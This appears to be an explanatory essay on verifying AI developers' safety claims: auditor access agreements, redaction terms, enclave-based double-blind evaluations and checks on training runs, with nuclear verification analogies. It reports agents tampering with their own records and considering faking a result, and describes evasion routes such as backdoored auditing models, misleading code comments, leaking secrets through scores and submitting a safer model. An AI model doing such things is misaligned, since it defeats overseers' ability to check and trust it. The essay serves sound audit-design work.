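OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, defended the choice of access by saying that assessors get the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

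Her defence is strongest for a claim that everyone has already thought of. But OpenAI has given another reason for bringing in outsiders, writing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that their assessments protect against blind spots. An auditor who can only ask for evidence relevant to an agreed claim is poorly placed to find those.

OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal AI companies signed in September. According to the newsletter, OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord called for independent assessments of safety controls, which the agreements may well provide. The agreements don't meet the higher standard set by the pledge, but OpenAI could still meet it if it treats them as a first phase.

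### Approved staff and company attestations

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses Apollo's interviewees, but Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the company must be brought in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask it to approve more people.

Limiting interviews to a list of approved staff has some advantages for both sides. The company can choose people who know the subject, tell them which secrets to protect, and keep a few auditors from interrupting hundreds of engineers. The auditors get to interview people who have set aside time to talk. But the employee who most needs to talk to an auditor may be someone whose warning a manager ignored, and that person is unlikely to volunteer if the company has to be told first.

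Apollo also has difficulty publishing what it learns in conversation. It can use such information only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a company attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and report any it finds without relying on the engineer. If the records are out of scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI can fairly say that the engineer may be wrong and that a published report shouldn't rest on gossip. But by asking, Apollo reveals what somebody has been saying, and if the list of approved staff is short, OpenAI may quickly work out who.

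An auditor could reduce that risk by asking for attestations in batches that cover routine subjects as well as sensitive ones. For example, a request for the operating hours of every monitor over three months doesn't point to a particular engineer.

Employees also had reason to be careful because OpenAI had recently dismissed three people who worked on safety and were closely involved with METR's inquiry. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators. The stated reason, which thezvi reports second-hand, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

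The three former employees have drawn attention to OpenAI's retreat from its promise. Mikita Balesni said he watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already committed to employee-like access. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

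The two accounts could both be true. Someone can break a rule on sharing information while believing that the chief executive has promised to share it. Without knowing what the three disclosed, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. But the remaining staff now know that helping an auditor can be followed by dismissal. An access agreement should therefore come with a written notice telling employees what they may tell the auditor, whom to ask when unsure, and that the company won't punish them for answering within those limits.

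### Control over the published text

Companies and auditors argue most about who decides what the public reads. OpenAI has had a different degree of control over that decision in each of four engagements.

| Engagement | OpenAI's power over the text | What readers can learn about changes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Its communications and legal teams had to approve the post | METR disclosed that the post needed approval |
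| Hugging Face inquiry, August | It could redact anything non-public, except the broad scope and terms of the work | METR described redactions in wording agreed with OpenAI, and stated whether anything else important was missing |
| Pilot review, published in October | It could redact sensitive information from a public summary | METR and Redwood couldn't disclose the redactions independently |
| Apollo's assessment, agreed in November | It may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

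OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. However, METR (2026) conducted its June evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement and introduced its post with a note that OpenAI "required review and approval" of it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though OpenAI may have changed its practice in between.

The pilot researchers had the deepest access to OpenAI's code but the least freedom to write about it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood agreed to this and said they expected more transparency in future. For a first trial, a company may grant more access if it knows that little will be published, and the private report can still lead it to fix problems. But readers of the summary can't tell whether a redaction removed a password or serious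 criticism of the company.

The Hugging Face inquiry dealt with this problem better. When OpenAI removed something, it and METR tried to agree on wording that described the removal. In case they couldn't, the report also opens with a statement on whether any other redaction mattered to the conclusions, and METR could state that none did, except where the text said so. A company can accept such a statement without revealing any secrets.

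The agents' reasoning was the hardest material to agree on. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of it. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. In places they weren't sure what the original meant. They left out one agent's thoughts about faking a successful result because the passage wasn't among the 30 and they didn't understand it well enough to paraphrase it. A cap on the number of quotations is easy to administer, but it applies whether or not a passage contains a trade secret.

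Besides influencing redactions, OpenAI commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. An inspected party knows the systems and can catch mistakes, but its comments can also soften a report without removing any facts.

The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. These concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

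Some readers concluded that such a report shouldn't be called independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite METR again. That is a fair objection to the arrangement, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong, and the report includes much that a company would rather not publish, such as how agents tampered with their own records. METR also reasonably argued that without its visit the public would have had only OpenAI's account. METR didn't see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it.

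Apollo's November terms are an improvement as written, but a bad motive for a redaction will be hard to prove, because records that embarrass a company are often also confidential. One way to test the motive is to check whether the company publishes the same kind of detail when it is flattering. For example, a developer that advertises how often its monitor catches bad behaviour can't easily claim that the number of misses is a trade secret.

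### Payment and work for rivals

Anthropic will fund Faculty's evaluation directly. Anthropic and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies were already business partners, having announced a joint business group in December 2025.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture's arrangement appears to fail that condition. An auditor who writes a harsh report could damage a partnership worth far more than the audit. A very large firm like Accenture can survive the loss of one client more easily than a small one, but that argument gets weaker as the shared business grows.

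Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access or reporting. It has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, as Tom's Guide reported in October. METR already refuses payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the models. OpenAI gave it $400,000 of credits, without which METR would have had to raise that money or examine far less of the Hugging Face data.

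Money also complicates the Goodfire agreement. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. In the newsletter's view, Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That work may still make the models safer, but a company that wants independent confirmation of a claim should probably get it from one of the other three.

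The simplest way for a company to keep its secrets from competitors is to ban its auditor from working for them, but this would also prevent the auditor from comparing how different companies' models misbehave. METR investigated OpenAI's agents and by October was investigating incidents at Anthropic, which a ban on the whole organisation would have ruled out. With so few qualified evaluators, each company might end up with an auditor that had never seen another company's systems.

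A waiting period for individual auditors does less damage than one for their whole firm, because colleagues who haven't read OpenAI's training code could still audit Anthropic. The firm would need enough staff to keep the two teams apart, which favours large firms such as Accenture over nonprofits.

### Requests that get no answer

A company can block a request without refusing it if it keeps saying that it is still looking into the matter until the auditor's time runs out. A three-week delay would take up half of Transluce's six-week on-site assessment and about a sixth of Apollo's four-month one.

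Treaties set deadlines for access, and an access agreement can do the same. The auditor and the company could keep a shared log of every request, listing its date and the person responsible for answering it. Within, say, five working days, the company would have to supply the material, offer a substitute or give a written ground for refusing. If it did none of these, the auditor could record the request as refused.

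The company might reasonably want to exclude trivial or very expensive requests from that rule. OpenAI replied to the proposal of 3 August that rebuilding the full data would take too long, and an auditor should be prepared to accept that kind of answer for a while. But the investigators could describe the gap in their draft, and nine days later OpenAI had collected most of what they wanted. An auditor who has to concede something in a negotiation should keep the right to publish the list of unanswered requests, even if the company insists on wording the entries so that they reveal no secrets.

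## Running tests whose secret inputs the auditor never reads

Even a generous access agreement only works if somebody outside the company is allowed to read the secret. But a developer may refuse to hand over its weights, and the auditor may refuse to hand over its test questions in case the developer trains the model on them. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads, and tried to solve it with equipment that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result.

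### Checking a warhead without learning its design

The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and other weapons that were ready for launch. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), on-site inspections under these treaties mostly involved simple measurement. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need more, because inspectors would have to know that a sealed container held a real warhead and not a dummy. They could find out by measuring the container's radiation, but a detailed reading would also reveal how the warhead was built.

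An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. A detector inside a closed box records the object's radiation, a computer compares the reading with agreed thresholds, and a green or red light shows the result.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted the agency to monitor material from their weapons programmes without learning weapon designs. The equipment would check a few properties, such as whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the parties never put the arrangement into force.

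Both sides have to trust the box, but each has a reason not to. The warhead's owner fears that the box secretly stores the reading. The inspector fears that it has a hidden switch that turns on the green light regardless of what is in the container. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the owner won't let the inspector take the box home and open it, because it might still hold secret information about the warhead.

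Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it learn to make them. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, so Norwegians played the state with the warhead and British officials played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

The two countries also designed a simple information barrier together, so that neither had to accept the other's machine. Simple equipment is cheap enough to build in many copies, so an inspector can pick some at random for the measurement and take others apart. A host that had rigged many of them would run a high risk of getting caught.

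### The zero-knowledge warhead test

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that produces no secret reading, so it needs no box to hide one. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The test shows whether an item matches one that inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps a warhead they chose themselves from a deployed missile.

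A beam of neutrons passes through the item to detectors on the far side. How many neutrons reach each detector depends on the material in the way, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. The owner prevents this by secretly loading each detector with a count beforehand.

Suppose a genuine item lets 4,000 neutrons through at one position. The owner preloads that detector with a count of 6,000, and after the test it shows about 10,000. At another position, where a genuine item lets 2,500 through, the owner preloads 7,500. Every detector ends up at about 10,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image.

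Counts like these vary by chance, typically by about their square root, so a normal reading is 10,000 give or take 100. The preload must vary by chance too. If the owner always loaded exactly 6,000, only the neutrons from the test would vary, by about 63. An inspector who saw enough readings could estimate that spread and square it to recover the secret 4,000. When the preload varies in the same way, the spread is about 100 at every position, and the inspector can't use it to work out the secret count.

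If the owner presents a substitute that lets only 3,000 neutrons through, the detector shows about 9,000. The shortfall from the expected figure is ten times the usual variation, so the inspector can be confident that the items differ. The inspector also learns the size of the difference at that position, so the test reveals nothing only if the owner neither cheats nor makes a mistake.

The owner could try to hide the substitute by preloading its detector to 7,000, since 7,000 and 3,000 also make 10,000. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with the genuine item and which with the item under test. If the genuine item gets the set meant for the substitute, its detector reads 11,000 and the substitute's reads 9,000. The inspector has a 50% chance of catching the owner in one round, and about a 97% chance over five.

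Glaser and his colleagues suggested detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, because a detector without electronics has fewer places to hide a switch. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston reported a successful laboratory trial that used metal cubes in place of warhead parts.

### The same test on an AI model

The closest AI counterpart is a secure enclave, whose data even the computer's owner can't read. It resembles the information barrier more than the zero-knowledge test, because the machine holds the secret and everybody has to trust that the machine won't leak it.

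Suppose an auditor has 500 secret questions about dangerous biology, and a developer has a model whose weights it won't share. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a procedure in which the auditor agrees on the test with a regulator and doesn't show it to the developer. In the variation below, the developer approves the test program too:

1. The two sides agree on a test program and on what it may release, for example the percentage of questions to which the model gave dangerous help.
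2. A computer loads the program into an enclave. The enclave creates a fresh encryption key, and the hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running and which key belongs to it.
3. Each side checks the hardware maker's signature and compares the software's fingerprint with that of the program it approved. Changing a single character of the program would change the fingerprint.
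4. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result. A second signed statement ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program.

The order of the steps matters because neither side can take back a secret after sending it to the wrong program. Each side has several things to check before step 4.

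| | The developer checks | The auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Test program | It can't copy the weights into the result | It runs every question and won't show them to the developer |
| Other side's code | The grading code can't reach the network | The code that runs the model can't reach the network |
| Machine | The signature is valid and the debugging features are off | The same, and that the developer can't forge the signature |
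| Result | It contains no more detail than agreed | It contains enough detail to show whether the test was any good |
| Model | The encrypted file is the one it means to submit | The file's fingerprint matches the model that customers use |

Reading the other side's code is easy if both use public software, but companies often don't. The code that runs a commercial model may contain trade secrets, and so may the auditor's grading code. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried to address this problem with its PySyft software. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that PySyft splits code into pieces too basic to contain a trade secret. PySyft lets a company hide some passages, but those passages may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. An auditor could then approve code without reading all of it.

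### Trials since 2024

OpenMined tried an earlier version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. The researcher who wrote the test worked from made-up files in the same format as the real ones.

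With everybody on one call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computation. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation this way, but neither had anything to lose if it failed. The researcher could also see the model's whole design, which a company would want to hide.

The following year Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of their own procedure. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time could use only ordinary processors, not graphics chips. They compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter to make it fit.

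The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the price. Most of the difference came from not using graphics chips, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with graphics chips might reduce the overhead to about five times.

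Compression also affected the results. The model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. On a test of toxic replies the two versions were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The knowledge gap matters to an auditor looking for dangerous knowledge, because a compressed copy could seem safer than the model the company sells, even with an attestation that one is a compressed version of the other.

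The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

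Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned about the method but not how safe the model was. The model, which Google had described on release as the fastest and cheapest of its family, ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Most current models from the leading companies would need many chips at once.

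The joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), concludes that the method gives both sides cryptographic guarantees, but its account of the trial is more modest. Google's engineers found that running the model only on publicly available code was too large a task, so some of the code stayed secret and outside the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Isaac, Messing and Lum write for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that the company cannot see the evaluator's questions, but AVERI had to take part of that on trust.

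The report cites Nvidia's measurements, which put the enclave's computing overhead below 5%. The legal agreements and code review were the expensive part. Likewise, in the 2024 trial, human work took up nearly all of the 28 minutes.

An ordinary API already keeps a model's weights from an evaluator, so these trials mostly added protection for the evaluator's questions. An auditor who has been refused evidence instead needs enclaves that can analyze material the developer won't show to anyone. In the virology case, an enclave could run the controlled search of the training data without the developer learning which papers the auditor was looking for.

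There is one report of a test that looked inside a large model in this way. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics chips. The evaluators recorded the model's internal activity with a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The enclave slowed this work by about a third, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use, because the tool sends far more data between the processor and the graphics chips, and the enclave encrypts all of it. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the enclaves, so other evaluators should repeat the measurement before relying on it.

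NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that involve sensitive data, and to draw on the results for voluntary standards. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules require security during audits but give little guidance on how to achieve it.

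### Leaking results, swapped models and new questions

An enclave protects whatever the two sides agreed not to release, but the result they do release may give secrets away. A dishonest auditor could write grading code that hides a stolen secret in the decimal places of a score. Fifteen decimal places can carry ten letters, while a score rounded to the nearest whole percent can carry only one, so the developer should insist on rounding and limit the number of runs. A password is short enough to leak this way, though model weights are far too large.

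Rounding gives the auditor less information, and a score alone may not show that a test was poor. AVERI avoided this problem because it received the model's answers. But answers to questions about weapons may be hazardous. The two sides could agree that the enclave releases the score plus a small random sample of answers, and that only a vetted specialist reads the sample.

A developer can also submit a safer model than the one it sells. The attestation identifies only the file the enclave tested, not what runs on the company's other computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends checking that the code and weights in the evaluation match those used in training or deployment. Schnabl and colleagues would do this by running the public service in enclaves as well. Each enclave would load only a model whose fingerprint matched the audited one, and each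 reply would come with a signed statement that customers could check.

That would be a big change for a company that serves millions of people. Until then, an auditor could put some of the same questions to the public service and compare its answers with those from the enclave. The auditor would have to treat those questions as exposed afterwards. The comparison would need a fair number of questions, since a model often gives different answers to the same question and the public service may add filters.

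Fixed tests also suit investigations poorly. METR's investigators at OpenAI kept changing their requests because each batch of transcripts showed them what was missing. If both sides had to approve every new query, and each approval took as long as the 2024 trial, twenty queries would take everyone more than nine hours. Lawyers reviewing real trade secrets would take much longer.

The two sides could instead approve a set of queries in advance. An auditor might be allowed to count, sort and compare any records in the enclave, with a daily limit on the amount of output. This works for questions like "how many transcripts mention the message board?" It works less well when the auditor needs to read a strange transcript before deciding what to ask next, because someone still has to go into a secure room to read it.

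### When the inspected party owns the machine

The chip that signs an attestation usually sits in a building that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop people with physical access from reading the data, but they also cite published attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from how the machine behaves or interfere with its memory. Researchers have shown that physical access can defeat the protection on several kinds of enclave, and a state or a large company has the access and the engineers to do this.

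How much this matters depends on who might cheat. A company may not attack its own servers to read 500 questions, because it would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation, but a state that wants to hide a military model might well try. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Moving the machine to a neutral data centre would help if neither side could reach it alone. The same work describes a sealed casing that destroys the chip inside if it detects tampering. The casing is for a separate processor that would monitor AI chips, but enclaves could use one too. Software flaws are easier to deal with because the attestation identifies the exact software, so the two sides can stop accepting any version with a known weakness.

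Another remedy is to let someone else control the decryption keys. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a server that releases keys only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. Anthropic was designing this for its own security and its customers' privacy, but it was also exploring whether other organisations could check the software and run key servers themselves. In an audit, a regulator or the auditor could hold the key that decrypts the questions. With this arrangement, AVERI would have had to trust Google less. It wouldn't protect against an attack on the machine after it receives the key.

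Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each side can rely on the result from the enclave it trusts. This makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal. Suppose that each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. Faking all three results requires breaking all three enclaves, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance. But breaking any one of them exposes the weights, and the chance of that is about 14%. A developer would have good reason to object, so this remedy suits less valuable secrets better than weights.

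### An AI system that reads the secret files

Some questions are too complicated for a test program. Checking a developer's claim that it never rewarded its model for deceiving users, for example, requires evidence that is scattered through the training code, where no simple search will find it. An AI system could read all of the code inside an enclave, follow up whatever looked suspicious and report only "violation", "no violation" or "can't tell". The enclave would then delete everything the AI system had read, whereas a human inspector couldn't forget it on request.

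*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this kind of approach potentially very useful, because it might verify complicated claims without revealing anything else, but says it depends on favourable developments in AI. Both sides would have to trust the AI system much as the UK and Norway had to trust their box, and an AI model is harder to take apart than the box.

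The auditor would need to know how often the AI reader misses violations. In the *AuditBench* experiments, an AI auditor found the hidden behaviour in 58% of attempts with its best tool, though it was questioning models rather than reading code. The two sides could measure the AI reader's skill by giving it code in which the auditor had planted violations. This test would probably overestimate that skill, because a developer would hide a real violation more carefully than the auditor would hide a planted one.

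Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer broke the rule, and the AI reader wrongly reports a violation in 5% of innocent cases. If the reader catches 90% of real violations, a verdict of "no violation" lowers the auditor's suspicion to about 3%. If it catches 58%, suspicion falls only to 10%. A verdict of "violation" from the better reader raises suspicion to about 82%, so nearly one accusation in five would be wrong. Suspicion that high justifies sending a vetted person to read the suspicious passage, but not imposing a fine.

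The auditor would also have to trust the AI reader to report truthfully. METR's investigators used an OpenAI model to study transcripts of OpenAI's agents, and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. A developer that supplied the reader could train it to report "no violation" whenever it encountered a particular phrase, then put that phrase in the code. Even without a hidden trigger, the developer could add a comment saying that the file had already passed review, which might mislead any AI system that read it.

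If the auditor supplied the model that reads the secret inputs, the developer would instead worry that the model might leak them. A three-way verdict can leak only a little, as long as the auditor can't keep asking questions, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among a million. The developer could therefore accept a model it didn't choose more easily than the auditor could, provided the developer controlled the number of questions.

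Both sides might prefer an openly available model that each can study beforehand. They could also borrow the random choice from the warhead test. The developer would first fix the contents of its files with a cryptographic fingerprint, and the auditor would then choose at random which of several approved models reads them. The developer then couldn't tailor a trigger to one model without risking that another would report it. Text that misleads every model would still work, so the auditor should include misleading comments in the practice cases and see which models they mislead.

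## Checking a training run without receiving the model or the data

An enclave can search a developer's dataset for virology papers without showing the data to anyone. But finding none doesn't prove that the developer trained its model on that dataset, because it could have trained on a different one and put a clean file into the enclave. An auditor also needs evidence that links the finished weights to the data, code and computing that supposedly produced them.

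Suppose a developer claims that the data for a training run contained no virology papers and that the run took fewer than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the limit in a treaty. The developer wants to keep the weights, the data and the training code secret. The auditor can test both claims by having a trusted computer repeat small parts of the run. Researchers proposed this idea in 2021 under the name "proof-of-learning".

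### Fixing the record before the auditor chooses

The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. The check then goes as follows:

1. During training, the developer computes a commitment for each checkpoint, for each segment's data, and for the code and settings. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file's content without revealing it. The developer sends the commitments to the auditor and keeps the files.
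2. After the run, the auditor picks segments at random.
3. For each one, the developer loads the starting checkpoint, the data and the code onto a small cluster of computers that both sides trust. The cluster recomputes the fingerprints and stops if any of them differs from the commitment.
4. The cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.
5. The cluster reports only "match" or "mismatch" and erases the files.

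A fingerprint is typically 64 characters long, however big the file. The developer should add a random number to each file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise an auditor who guessed what a short file contained could fingerprint the guess and see whether it matched.

The developer must commit to its training segments before the auditor selects which ones to check. If the auditor named 300 segments first, the developer could prepare those honestly and invent the rest. Once it has committed, it can't replace a false segment that the auditor picks. It also helps if the developer commits during training, because one that commits only at the end has had months to construct a fake history.

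*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes making the cluster trustworthy by having each side guard against the cheating it fears. The auditor would supply, operate and physically protect the chips. The developer would limit what leaves over the network and check that nobody walks out with a storage device.

Rerunning parts of the training takes significant computing power. Suppose the original run used 10,000 chips for 100 days, and the developer divided it into 10,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them would take 3% of the original computing, or 30 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. If the developer divided the run into 100,000 segments instead, repeating 300 would take three days, but the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints, each at least a terabyte for a model with a trillion parameters.

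### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

A rerun of honest training can still end with slightly different weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each calculation, so the order of the calculations affects the result. In one common 16-bit format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0 because the format rounds −65,503 to −65,504.

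Different chips add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh et al., 2026) gives an example of a short multiplication whose correct answer is about 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0. Such differences can accumulate over a whole training run, so an auditor who insisted on identical weights would accuse honest developers.

The auditor can instead accept any result that is close enough. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network calculations, sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation. If the two sides disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation and checks it. Training continues at full speed, but a cheater can try to hide a harmful change within the tolerance. Badash and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that such tolerances are safe against someone who deliberately exploits them.

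A developer can also make its training exactly repeatable. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model that the company Gensyn trained this way. Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order and generates the same random numbers on every machine. Anyone can replay a training step on a single computer, including some Apple computers, and get exactly the same result.

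Gensyn's training run took 29.5 days on 48 chips and was about five times slower than it would have been with ordinary optimised software. Fingerprinting the model after every step cut the speed by a further 22%, though Gensyn expects to remove most of that slowdown. Few companies would accept a fivefold slowdown on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Gensyn also published the data and the weights, so the project showed that exact recomputation works but didn't test whether it can work while they are kept secret.

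Badash and colleagues avoid the slowdown by imitating the developer's chip. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and then reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The auditor needs to know only which chip the developer used. But imitating a chip is slow, with an overhead of around 10,000 times according to one expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. An auditor could use tolerances to check most of the work and imitation to settle a dispute about one operation.

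### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* checks catch at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. Detecting smaller violations takes many more checks.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
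|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula holds only if a false segment always fails the check. If a loose tolerance lets half of the false segments through, 300 checks have only about a 78% chance of catching a run in which 1% of segments are false.

Random checks are a good way to verify compliance with the computing limit. If the developer declares 10,000 segments and each rerun takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, the whole run took about 8 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit. A developer that had used 20% or 30% more than it declared would have to falsify a large share of the segments, and a few dozen checks would probably expose it.

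Random checks are a poor way to test the virology claim, because fifty papers would fit into a single segment. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a tiny violation could still be harmful. For a data ban, the auditor should have an enclave search all of the committed data and use random checks to confirm that the run followed the record. A developer could still put the papers into one segment without declaring them.

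*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a related trick called "glueing". The developer trains one model on banned data and another on permitted data, then joins parts of the two training records into a single history. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join, so random checks will probably miss that one.

As a defence, the auditor can run low-compute tests on every segment of the training run. One checks for a sudden jump in the weights. Another checks whether a checkpoint has memorized any of its declared data. Training usually leaves traces of the most recent data, so a checkpoint without them is suspicious. The auditor can also help choose the random starting weights and the order of the data, which makes a false history much harder to construct in advance. These tests would probably detect two runs joined together more easily than fifty extra papers in the training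 data, which might barely change the weights.

Researchers have tried such tests in only a few experiments. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning. The auditor would then have to check how the model produced that data.

### Runs that nobody declared

Random checks draw only on the record the developer submitted, so they can't find a run the developer never declared. To find such a run, the auditor has to look for computing power that the record doesn't account for, both in known data centres and in hidden ones.

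Compute accounting is the method for known data centres. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, which supply 1.8 million chip-days over 90 days. If reruns confirm declared jobs that needed 1.6 million chip-days, the remaining 200,000 are unexplained, which is too few for a banned run that needed 500,000. But this margin shrinks as better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing.

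A company could try to fill the gap on paper by declaring the same job twice or by adding useless calculations to its code without running them. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the useless calculations are harder to detect.

Power meters help check the declarations. If the chips draw more electricity than the declared jobs need, or those jobs seem to take too long, the company may be running something else. But a company can disguise its power use, so power readings are weaker evidence than reruns.

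Network connections are harder to disguise, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting these connections to prevent large training runs. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could have fast connections to each other but share only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry the model's answers to customers but not the data needed to train across many groups. Inspectors would need to examine the cables to check this, but they would not need to see the code.

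Hidden data centres are a different problem. Satellite images, including infrared ones, may reveal a large building that gives off a lot of heat, but a state could put its chips underground, under water or in an ordinary-looking factory. It could also spread a run across many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published *Mechanisms*, therefore recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would record where each chip went and later visit a random sample of the chips to check that they were still there.

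Hiding a data centre also requires people. For example, a state that wanted to build one under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before, and someone at that company might reveal the project.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025 that hadn't been peer-reviewed, organises these methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the whole system. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

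| Layer | How it would work | Could the inspected party block it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Yes, by using other chips or refusing checks for tampering | Researchers with small budgets have broken similar features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Yes, by refusing to install them | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
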